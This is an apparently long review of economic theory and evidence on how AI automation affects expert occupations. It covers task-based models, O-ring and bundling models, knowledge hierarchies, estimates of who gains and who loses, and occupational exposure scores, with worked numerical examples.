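Most task-based models placed machines in one part of the range of tasks, usually among routine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, let machines take over two separate blocks, one among simple tasks and one among complex tasks. They used only two groups of workers, low-skill and high-skill, to keep the mathematics manageable. They defined high-skill automation as an expansion of the block among complex tasks, and named accounting, management consulting, radiology and general practice among the occupations that faced it.

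The group that loses tasks always does worse than the other group. Whether its real pay falls depends on how much capital the economy has. When capital is scarce, renting machines is expensive, so replacing experts with them saves little money and the productivity effect is weak. The table shows the effect of high-skill automation where the two groups compete directly for some tasks.

| Capital | High-skill pay | Low-skill pay |
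|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Falls | Falls |
| Moderately abundant | Falls | Rises |
| Very abundant | Rises | Rises |

The first row shows the ripple effect at its strongest, since automating only experts' work makes all workers poorer. The effect requires experts to do some tasks below the machines' upper block, next to those of low-skill workers. If experts do only the tasks above that block, the machines separate the two groups and the ripple disappears. Its strength also depends on how much better experts are than low-skill workers at the tasks on the border between them. If experts are barely better, they displace low-skill workers easily and the loss spreads almost evenly. If they are far better at complex work but have little advantage in simple work, they keep to complex work and bear the loss themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo liken the ripple effect to the movement of US graduates into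 lower-skilled jobs after 2000.

In this model, high-skill automation always narrows the pay gap between high-skill and low-skill workers, and low-skill automation always widens it. Because the model has a single high-skill group, it cannot show AI reducing translators' pay while raising surgeons' pay. A narrower pay gap also need not mean a more equal society. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, find that automating more tasks always reduces labour's share of national income, so the owners of machines gain relative to workers as a whole.

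The results change when the stock of capital has time to grow. At first, automation raises demand for machines and pushes up their rental price, which reduces the savings from automating. High returns then attract investment until the price falls back to its old level. In the long run total wages rise, so automation cannot reduce the pay of both groups, and low-skill workers always gain from high-skill automation. High-skill workers can still lose from it, because everyone shares the productivity gain but only they are displaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that a tax on capital, an obvious response to rising inequality, could slow the investment that brings wages back up.

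These results are about pay in an economy where everyone always has a job and wages adjust freely. Where wages do not adjust freely, some of the loss would appear as unemployment. The model also assumes that employers can separate each task from the rest of a job, which is doubtful for many professionals.

In *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026), machines take over tasks of intermediate complexity, rather than the most complex ones, when low-skill wages are low and machines are expensive to use in simple tasks. As machines improve, employment and pay polarise, and the skill premium can change direction. A fall in experts' relative pay at one stage of AI's development would therefore not show that it will keep falling.

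### If machines can do every task

Task-based models usually contain a force that stops automation before it covers every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, point out that automation makes human labour cheaper relative to machines, which gives inventors less reason to automate and more reason to create new tasks for people. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, they end up doing every task.

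Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in that case. He assumes that every kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The first assumption covers even work that seems to need a human touch, though a perfect artificial therapist may take an enormous amount of computing power.

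Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes logistics, energy production and advancing science, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature, customer support and judicial work. In the long run, machines take part in all bottleneck work, because any essential task left only to people would eventually limit the growth that increasing compute makes possible. People may keep doing some supplementary work without machines because compute is more useful elsewhere.

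Once machines can do all essential tasks, human pay no longer rises with output. Autor shows this with two formulas. While workers hold essential tasks, pay equals output times task share divided by group size, so it doubles when output doubles. After full automation, output is proportional to compute plus human work converted into compute, and workers earn the value of the compute their work saves. Suppose an hour of legal research would take 20 units of compute, and a unit used elsewhere produces goods worth $3. No one would pay a lawyer more than $60 for that hour, even if the number of data centres doubled. People earn the most in whichever of their tasks would take machines the most compute. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, since otherwise machines would take them over.

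In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers now perform about 10^21, and that the long-run limit could be 10^54. On these figures, the world's billions of human brains still perform far more operations than its computers, so labour's share would approach zero only after compute had grown far beyond today's level. The comparison is rough because a computer may need far fewer operations than a whole brain performs to do a professional task.

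Total wages still end up at least as high as before, because a small cross-section of workers could always withdraw and reproduce the old economy among themselves, and competitive markets would not pay them less than they could earn there. This argument applies to total wages, not to those of any one profession, and it is weaker if the old economy needs land or energy that the machines also compete for. When Restrepo assumes that AI also does scientific research, technology keeps improving and wages can rise with it, but output grows faster than wages.

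### Tasks that stay human

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the opposite possibility, that some essential tasks stay hard to automate. They treat tasks as weak links, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with instant, free and perfect diagnoses still needs people to operate and to nurse. In the model this means an elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, below 1, and their preferred value is 0.3. (The σ of the skill-biased model concerned groups of workers instead.)

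If machines supply an unlimited amount of some tasks and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(λ/(1−λ)), where *s* is those tasks' initial share of GDP and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third. The gain depends heavily on λ.

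| Elasticity between tasks (λ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or above | No limit | No limit |

The evidence for a low λ is indirect. Most estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits for λ because they include the effect of handing new tasks to machines. The trend in computers' share of US business income is also consistent with a low λ. It fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even as computing power grew enormously, which is what happens when something becomes plentiful and other things remain scarce. But these figures come from machines that could do a limited range of tasks, and a small difference in λ matters a great deal when output of a task becomes unlimited. At 0.7, the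 top of the range, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 160 percent. The formula also understates what an economy could produce once displaced analysts took up the remaining work, because it leaves out that gain.

Long-run growth depends on whether the last human tasks disappear. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Autor gives as 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. In simulations calibrated to past US automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When Jones and Tonetti assume that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes more generally that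 growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes how much weak links will limit growth. Bayesian Investor forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, because he or she expects automation to come sooner. Other models produce explosive growth by assumption. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whose work Autor summarises, set the elasticity within each sector at 1, which removes the bottlenecks.

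In the limit, labour's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's economy and to one in the economy where 5 percent of tasks stay human. A single essential task that people must do is enough to produce the second outcome instead of the first. Machines may even be capable of that task. If the law requires a human to do it, no amount of compute can substitute for the person, and Restrepo's first premise fails.

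A high labour share would not necessarily protect today's professionals. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the last resembles analytical work, and displaced analysts would have to compete for the others with the people who already do them.

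Rising pay can also mislead experts before full automation. While a profession still holds a scarce task, progress elsewhere makes that task more valuable and raises the profession's pay. Restrepo compares what happens next under two constraints. If compute is the constraint, machines take over gradually and pay adjusts smoothly to the cost of compute. If the constraint is knowing how to automate the task, there is already enough compute when someone finds the method, so pay drops suddenly once machines can do the profession's last protected task. In this second case, the experts whose pay is rising fastest may lose the most.

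## Theory: expert jobs as bundles of tasks

Few expert jobs divide into separate tasks as neatly as the standard task-based model assumes. A lawyer who reads the documents also advises the client about them, and can put time saved on reading into the advice. In models that treat a job as a bundle of connected tasks, automating some of them can raise or lower the expert's pay, and the number of people in the profession can move in the opposite direction.

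### O-ring jobs

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which every step has to go right, because output depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together, not added. For example, an excellent legal brief is worthless if the lawyer files it after the deadline. Kremer named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to the tasks within one person's job.

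The worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, *a*. The economist Alex Imas works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If the worker spreads the hours evenly, output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If a machine of quality θ takes over *k* tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks, and output becomes θ^*k* × (*ah*/(*n*−*k*))^(*n*−*k*).

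Suppose a job has five tasks, each done at quality 1, and a machine takes over two of them and does them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker now spreads the same time over three tasks, so each gets 5/3 of its earlier time, and output rises to (5/3)^3, or about 4.6 times its old level. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, output would hold steady even if the machine did its two tasks at a little under half the worker's quality.

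The worker usually earns more too, because each hour of work now produces more. The same job would have an exposure score of 40 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean that 40 percent of the work will soon disappear. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends two thirds longer preparing for a negotiation probably does not negotiate two thirds better. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output in the example would be about 2.2 times its old level. If extra time did not improve quality, the employer would gain only the freed hours.

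The table continues the example, with a machine of quality 1 taking over one task after another.

| Tasks automated | Output | Change from the latest task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | 4.63 | +2.19 |
| 3 | 6.25 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 5.00 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

Automating the second task adds more output than automating the first because it multiplies an output that is already larger. If automating each task costs 1.7 units of output, a firm loses by automating one task but gains by automating two. As the cost of AI falls, the firm automates nothing at first, then two tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect abrupt adoption even where AI improves smoothly.

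In the last rows, a worker who spends the whole day on the one remaining task does it at quality 5. This protects the worker, because a machine would have to match that quality to take over the task without reducing output. But automating the last task also saves the entire salary. In Imas's example, a $10 million investment to automate one task has a much higher return when that task is the only one left than when 19 others still need a person.

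For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose job has seven or eight, though exposure scores rate consultants as more exposed. A reader of the essay commented that, by the same logic, office workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how much a job is protected by having many tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are like random draws from the whole range, machines can do the entire job with probability β^τ. With β at 0.9, the probability is 90 percent for a job with one core task, 48 percent for a job with seven and 12 percent for a job with twenty. The assumption of random draws makes the formula optimistic for professionals. An analyst's tasks resemble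 one another, and a system that can analyse the data can probably also write the report on it, so machines may become able to do all the tasks at about the same time.

### From output per worker to headcount

Employment of experts may fall even as each expert becomes more productive. The number of jobs depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If productivity rises by a factor *g* and the price falls in proportion, customers buy *g*^ε times as much, where ε is the elasticity. Employment is then multiplied by *g*^(ε−1).

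| Rise in output per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | −29% | No change | +41% |
| 4.6 times (the O-ring example) | −54% | No change | +115% |
| 10 times | −68% | No change | +216% |

When productivity doubles and the price halves, each unit takes half the labour. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more and employment falls by 29 percent. If it is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and employment rises by 41 percent. The middle row assumes that customers value better work as much as they would value more of it.

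The bottom row corresponds to Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that a lawyer's remaining work could expand to fill the day, but points out that there may be less legal work to go round. In the arithmetic above, every lawyer keeps a job only if clients buy ten times as much legal service at a tenth of the price. Demand for some services, such as wills, is limited, and elasticities estimated from small price changes are a poor guide to the effect of a fall that large.

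Prices also have to fall. Suppose productivity doubles, but firms cut prices by only a quarter and keep the rest as profit. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy only 54 percent more, and employment drops by 23 percent. Licensing rules that keep a profession's fees high could therefore reduce its employment by holding back the extra demand.

### Removing simple tasks and removing expert tasks

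Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it matters a great deal which tasks a machine takes, whereas in the O-ring model it makes no difference. They start with two clerical jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Both jobs were full of routine tasks, so most models would predict that computers would affect them similarly.

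Autor and Thompson's model rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that tasks come in bundles, so anyone who holds a job must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do. They do not explain why bundles exist, but they give the example of travel expenses. No profession specialises in filing other people's expense claims, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

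Automation therefore changes who qualifies for a job. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work and left problems that need training. Fewer people could do what remained, so the model predicts higher pay and fewer clerks. Inventory clerks lost their most demanding tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do, so the model predicts lower pay and more clerks. Both predictions are relative to the economy as a whole, and the data match them.

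| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks lost to computers | Mostly the simpler ones | Mostly the more expert ones |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and appears mainly in one field, as engineering terms do. They then used software that represents meaning as numbers to compare official task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, and sorted the tasks into removed, retained and added.

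Between 1980 and 2018, relative pay rose and employment fell in occupations where computers removed simple tasks or new expert tasks appeared. The reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. Changes in the number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank without losing pay. Autor and Thompson compare a change in the number of tasks to a shift in demand for an occupation's workers, and a change in expertise to a shift in the supply of those workers. This would explain why routine jobs declined for decades while pay in many of them held up.

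The O-ring model can also explain some of the evidence. The expertise model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, but Autor and Thompson concede that demand for bookkeeping may have become saturated as clerks became more productive. With inelastic demand, the O-ring model also predicts fewer and better-paid clerks. It does not explain inventory clerks as easily, since their numbers nearly tripled while their pay fell, so they are better evidence for the expertise model.

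Slides for an MIT (2026) course apply the model to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. If they are the simple ones, wages rise and employment stays level or falls. Productivity rises in both cases.

The effect of AI on a profession therefore depends mainly on whether it first automates the tasks that need the most expertise or the least. If AI finds the precedents and people still devise the strategy, lawyers become fewer and better paid. If AI devises the strategy and people meet the client and file the papers, many more people can do the job and the lawyer's training loses its value. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter while opening others to newcomers.

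### Which jobs employers can split

Autor and Thompson take the bundle as given, but an employer may be able to break it up. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can assist with one task while a person still does both, or it can do that task alone and leave the person with the other. In a weak bundle, the tasks are cheap to separate, so AI takes over one and the person's job narrows. People then lose work if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the employer cannot remove the person, who keeps a share of the revenue that the better work brings in.

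Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a newsletter essay, finds both weak and strong bundles in accounting. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the chance of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and official projections show the occupation growing by 5 percent through 2034 while bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks decline by 6 percent. Recording transactions is a weak bundle, while an accountant's work is a strong one because it involves applying tax law to a particular client, signing the audit and bearing the legal risk. The projections could also turn out wrong, as the 94 percent estimate did. Together with the pay figures above, they suggest that a weak bundle reduces the number of clerks but is compatible with good pay for those who stay.

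According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Garicano gives several reasons why tasks stay bundled in one job. People may have to synchronise their actions, as when a barrister adapts each question to the previous answer. Doing one task may teach a worker what another requires. Or an employer may be able to judge only the combined result, so that if the tasks were split, nobody could tell whose part had failed. Jobs made up of separable tasks with easily checked results lack these ties. Once AI can do those tasks unaided, their price collapses unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for human service supports it.

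People can also lose tasks they do better than AI, because passing work back and forth takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and find that a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because it lies between steps that AI does well. For example, a person might do the middle step of a research memo in 20 minutes but need another 15 to read the AI's earlier work and brief it again. If correcting the AI's own attempt at that step takes 30 minutes, the firm saves time by giving the step to the AI.

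In Demirer and colleagues' data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. This fits the model, but another possible explanation is that neighbouring steps resemble each other.

Firms may also regroup the tasks that remain after automation into new jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a technical specialist checks the quality of the imaging software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and software oversight in one broad job, or divide them between a senior clinician and a specialist. Such changes can make a previously minor skill central to a job and remove the skill that used to justify the salary.

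Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that a strong bundle of tasks in a senior job may save that job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. AI can also cause firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, if it reduces the context people lose when they hand work over. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence of AI rearranging tasks within real projects is still limited.

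### Knowledge hierarchies

In professional firms, experts also work through other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamas, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) builds on an earlier model by Garicano in which people differ only in how much they know. Less knowledgeable people handle the ordinary work and pass on problems they cannot solve. More knowledgeable people, called solvers, spend their time on these exceptions, as partners in a law firm do when they answer questions from associates.

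A solver's time limits the size of the team. Suppose a partner needs a tenth of a day to answer a question, and each associate meets one problem a day and can solve 60 percent of them. Each associate brings 0.4 questions a day, so one partner can support 25 associates. If AI agents that solve 80 percent of problems replace the associates, the same partner can support 50 of them.

Ide and Talamas treat AI as a technology that turns computing power into any number of agents, all with the same fixed knowledge. Autonomous AI can do the work itself as well as give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise a person who does the work. According to Autor's lecture slides, the results depend on whether the AI is autonomous and how much it knows.

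| Kind of AI | Who benefits | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with the knowledge of an ordinary worker | The most knowledgeable | The least knowledgeable |
| Autonomous, with the knowledge of an expert adviser | Both the most and the least knowledgeable | People close to the AI's own level |
| Advisory only | The least knowledgeable | The most knowledgeable, who gain less |

An autonomous AI of modest ability competes with junior staff for ordinary work. Juniors also lose their best advisers, because the top experts leave human teams to supervise machines. A more capable autonomous AI gives cheap expert advice to the least knowledgeable workers, and people who know more than it does can still direct large numbers of agents. Professionals who know about as much as the AI lose out, because what they sell is now available for the price of computing power. This is the most direct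 account in the theory of how AI could displace skilled people, and the group at risk becomes more skilled as AI improves.

Advisory AI reduces inequality but produces less total output than autonomous AI, because it cannot take on work itself. Ide and Talamas therefore present the regulation of autonomy as a choice between output and equality. They also use the distinction to explain why empirical findings differ. Experiments in which novices gain most from AI gave people an assistant, while some studies of firms, where AI may replace labour outright, find that it favours skilled workers.

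### Estimates of who gains and who loses

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a quantitative model of jobs as bundles of tasks. They assume that people in the same occupation are good at different tasks. In the model, the logarithm of a person's pay depends on the average of their skills, weighted by the time the job gives to each task. When a machine takes over a task, the worker divides the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already takes.

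Suppose lawyers spend 20 percent of their time processing documents, 40 percent with clients, 10 percent in court and 30 percent drafting. If AI takes over document processing, the shares of the other three tasks become 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Suppose one lawyer has a skill of 1 at documents and 0 at everything else, and another has 0 at documents and 0.25 at everything else. Their average skill, weighted by time, is 0.2 in both cases, so they earn the same. After automation, the first lawyer's average falls to 0 and the second's rises to 0.25. Leaving aside any change in the profession's overall pay, the first lawyer loses 18 percent of pay and the second gains 5 percent, even though both have the same exposure score.

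To estimate workers' skills, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. They checked this method against workers' time diaries. They then used the pay and job changes of people in a long-running US survey that began in 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code. Once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann assumed that AI automates a fraction of each kind of task equal to its published exposure score, so the automation falls mostly on information processing.

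In the 2025 version, the main losers were office workers who had chosen their jobs because they were good at processing information, and who left and took large pay cuts. The biggest winners were newcomers whom those same tasks had previously kept out. In updated results, Freund and Mann (2026) also let the prices of each occupation's output adjust. In this version, moderate exposure raises pay on average, high exposure lowers it, and the largest gains and losses fall on people who stay in highly exposed occupations. The losers who stay are "trapped" because AI has also lowered pay in the jobs they would most likely move to. Changing one modelling assumption altered who bears the loss, so the details deserve less trust than the finding that people in the same occupation can fare very differently.

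In the 2026 results, AI also lowers the return to analytical skills and raises the return to social and skilled manual ones. Because high earners have more analytical skill, low earners do slightly better overall, though the average change at any pay level is at most about 3 percent.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) predicts much larger changes. In its model, AI can augment, automate or simplify tasks. Simplification lowers the skill a task requires, which helps less skilled workers most. Workers in the model also learn on the job and change occupations. In the scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent.

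Simplification produces nearly all of the narrowing, while automation and augmentation produce most of the rise in average pay. Verbal skills lose the most value, and manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. College subjects such as law, political science and philosophy lose value, while engineering, mechanics and architecture gain it. The occupations that add the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, as in the expertise model.

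These figures assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the costs that seem to keep less skilled workers from adopting it today, the pay ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the rise in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. The gain in average pay therefore seems to depend much more on universal adoption than the narrowing of the pay gap does. The estimates of what AI can do to each task also came from language models, although they agree with independent experts' assessments.

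In both models, analytical or verbal work loses value and pay gaps narrow, but for different reasons. Althoff and Reichardt find that automation has little effect on inequality, while Freund and Mann find that low earners gain because of the reshuffling of tasks that follows automation. Both also estimate skills from the same 1979 survey, whose members were mostly in their sixties when AI became able to draft contracts.

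The narrowing may not last. In the models in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), inequality between workers often falls as a technology improves and then rises again. Suppose a worker's output is the product of their skills at two tasks. One worker has skills of 5 and 3 and produces 15, while another has skills of 2 and 2 and produces 4. A machine with a skill of 4 at the first task helps only the weaker worker, who now produces 8, so the gap shrinks from 11 to 7. A machine with a skill of 10 at that task helps both workers, who now produce 30 and 20. The gap grows to 10 because the better worker's advantage at the second task is multiplied by the machine's higher skill at the first.

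Autor shows that who loses from simplification also depends on whether tasks can move between people. If they can, and a tool helps middle-skill workers most with simple tasks, those workers take work mainly from low-skill workers. If one person must do the whole of each job, the tool makes middle-skill workers closer substitutes for the most skilled workers, who then lose the pay premium they earned by being scarce. A consultant whose clients pay for one person's whole judgement is closer to the second case.

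### Doubts about the models

Autor, who co-wrote the expertise model, is sceptical of some related models. He calls Ide and Talamas's model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive", and says its relevance is unclear. His slides don't explain why, though the model describes each person, including a lawyer or doctor, only by a single number for knowledge. Ide and Talamas's model can also reconcile conflicting studies, but this is weak support for it, because a theory that predicts one result for advisory AI and the opposite for autonomous AI can fit either finding.

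Autor's broader complaint is that nearly all of this research concerns individual workers. Firms have usually had to reorganise before they benefited from a new technology, and he says that economists know "almost nothing" about how AI will change organisations. He also asks whether people can gain judgement without the grunt work that AI increasingly does for them. Ide and Talamas hold each person's knowledge fixed, but Althoff and Reichardt let it change. In their model, simplification leaves workers less skilled because easier tasks teach them less.

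Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models this concern by separating producing a first version of something (execution) from judging whether it is right (evaluation). He assumes that some evaluation always needs a person. If AI cuts the human labour needed for execution by 10 percent, and half of evaluation still needs people, total labour falls by 7.5 percent in a job that is 60 percent execution and by 5.7 percent in one that is 40 percent.

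At first, evaluators become scarcer relative to the work. In one of Gan's illustrations, software checks a fifth of all output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If AI doubles output, the checked share drops to 40 percent. This scarcity may raise evaluators' pay for a while.

The later effect comes through training. Junior staff learn to evaluate by executing and making mistakes, so if firms hire fewer juniors, the number of senior evaluators stays the same for years and then falls towards a permanently lower level. Gan has not tested this prediction, and the data to do so do not exist yet, because the juniors whom firms did not hire after 2022 would still be some way from senior posts.

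## Exposure scores and usage logs: which occupations AI reaches

Models of expert jobs predict what happens once machines can do certain tasks, but not which tasks machines can do. Economists estimate this with exposure scores, which measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known early scores put low-paid jobs at the greatest risk, while most recent ones rank well-paid jobs that require a degree among the most exposed.

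### How researchers build a score

Most researchers start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each of about 1,000 occupations. They rate every task against a fixed standard, turn the ratings into numbers and average them for each occupation.

Much recent work uses the standard from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. The paper gives each of 19,265 tasks one of three labels.

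| Label | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | A language model saves little time or lowers quality | 0 |
| Directly exposed | A chatbot alone could at least halve the time at equal quality | 1 |
| Exposed with software | Only extra software built on the model could halve the time | 0.5 |

Tasks that need software count for half because someone has to build and install it first. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a low score that leaves out these tasks and a high score that counts them in full.

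Interpreters and translators have a low score of 76.5 percent and a half-weight score of 82.4 percent. These figures fit an occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks, of which 13 are directly exposed, two are exposed only with added software and two are not exposed. The low score is then 13/17, the half-weight score is (13 + 2 × 0.5)/17, or 14/17, and the high score would be 15/17, about 88 percent.

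The standard does not separate helping a worker from replacing one, so a translator's score of 82.4 percent doesn't mean that AI can replace 82.4 percent of the work. Suppose all 17 tasks take equally long. If AI exactly halved the time for the 15 exposed tasks, a translator would save 44 percent of the working day. If AI did those tasks unaided, the translator would save 88 percent, but the score would be the same.

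The ratings are also rough. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells the kind of system they were rating. They labelled some activities themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, rather than to people who do the jobs. Contractors mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation they belonged to. One such activity was carrying out financial transactions, which casino cashiers do in person and online merchants do on a computer.

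Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it gave the same label as the human raters about two thirds of the time. When tasks that require additional software built on the LLM are counted as fully exposed, GPT-4 rated every task as exposed in 86 occupations, and the human raters did so in 15.

The half-weight scores imply that 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks are exposed, and 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are. In the human ratings, exposure rises with the preparation a job requires.

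| Preparation for the job | Example | Median pay | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwasher | $30,230 | 6% |
| 3 to 12 months | Bank teller | $38,215 | 16% |
| 1 to 2 years | Electrician | $54,815 | 26% |
| 2 to 4 years | Database administrator | $77,345 | 47% |
| More than 4 years | Lawyer | $81,980 | 43% |

Eloundou and colleagues compared the exposure scores with the skills each occupation needs. Writing and programming were associated with higher exposure, but critical thinking and science with lower. Many professionals may score highly because they write a great deal, so high scores do not show that judgement itself is exposed.

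The scores also reflect the technology of early 2023. Raters were told to imagine a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Current systems can work on a software project for hours, so the scores probably understate what AI can do.

### From the 47 percent estimate to language models

In the most famous early estimate, from 2013, Frey and Osborne concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Experts labelled the occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not, and an algorithm used those labels to estimate the risk for all 702 occupations in the study. The risk was highest in low-paid jobs that needed little education, but accountants were also rated 94 percent likely to be automated.

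Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different work. Suppose bookkeeping looks highly automatable on average, but 700 of 1,000 bookkeepers spend much of the week advising clients. Frey and Osborne's method would count all 1,000 as high-risk, while a method that looks at each person's tasks would count 300. Gupta and Kumar (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that assessing tasks instead of whole occupations reduces the high-risk share to between 9 and 14 percent across OECD countries.

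Later researchers measured AI separately from older technology. Michael Webb matched the text of patents to tasks, much as Kogan and colleagues did, and gave occupations different scores for robots, software and AI. He found that AI patents, unlike robot and software patents, were aimed at high-skill tasks. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked progress in AI to the abilities each occupation uses, as the OECD's 2021 scores did.

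The Eloundou scores tend to rise with Webb's software and AI scores and fall with his robot scores. After controlling for the other measures, they are also slightly lower where Frey and Osborne saw more risk. The change at the top of the rankings therefore comes partly from a change in the technology researchers were asked to consider.

Some newer scores rely on people who know the work. For the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, 1,640 workers in Poland judged how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers and used them to train a model that rated the remaining tasks. Workers know their own jobs better than contractors do but may be less aware of what current AI can do.

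### Observed exposure

Usage records show whether people actually use AI for the tasks that raters think it can do. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). The measure counts a task only if it is exposed under the Eloundou scheme and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to complementary use, in which a person works on the task with AI. It averages the results, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

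Suppose a financial analyst spends 40 percent of the week on reports that people hand to Claude entirely, 30 percent on spreadsheets that people build with Claude, 20 percent on tasks that AI could do but that rarely appear in the usage records, and 10 percent on client meetings. The analyst's observed exposure is 55 percent, because the reports count in full and the spreadsheets count at half. If the first three kinds of task are all directly exposed, the analyst's theoretical exposure is 90 percent.

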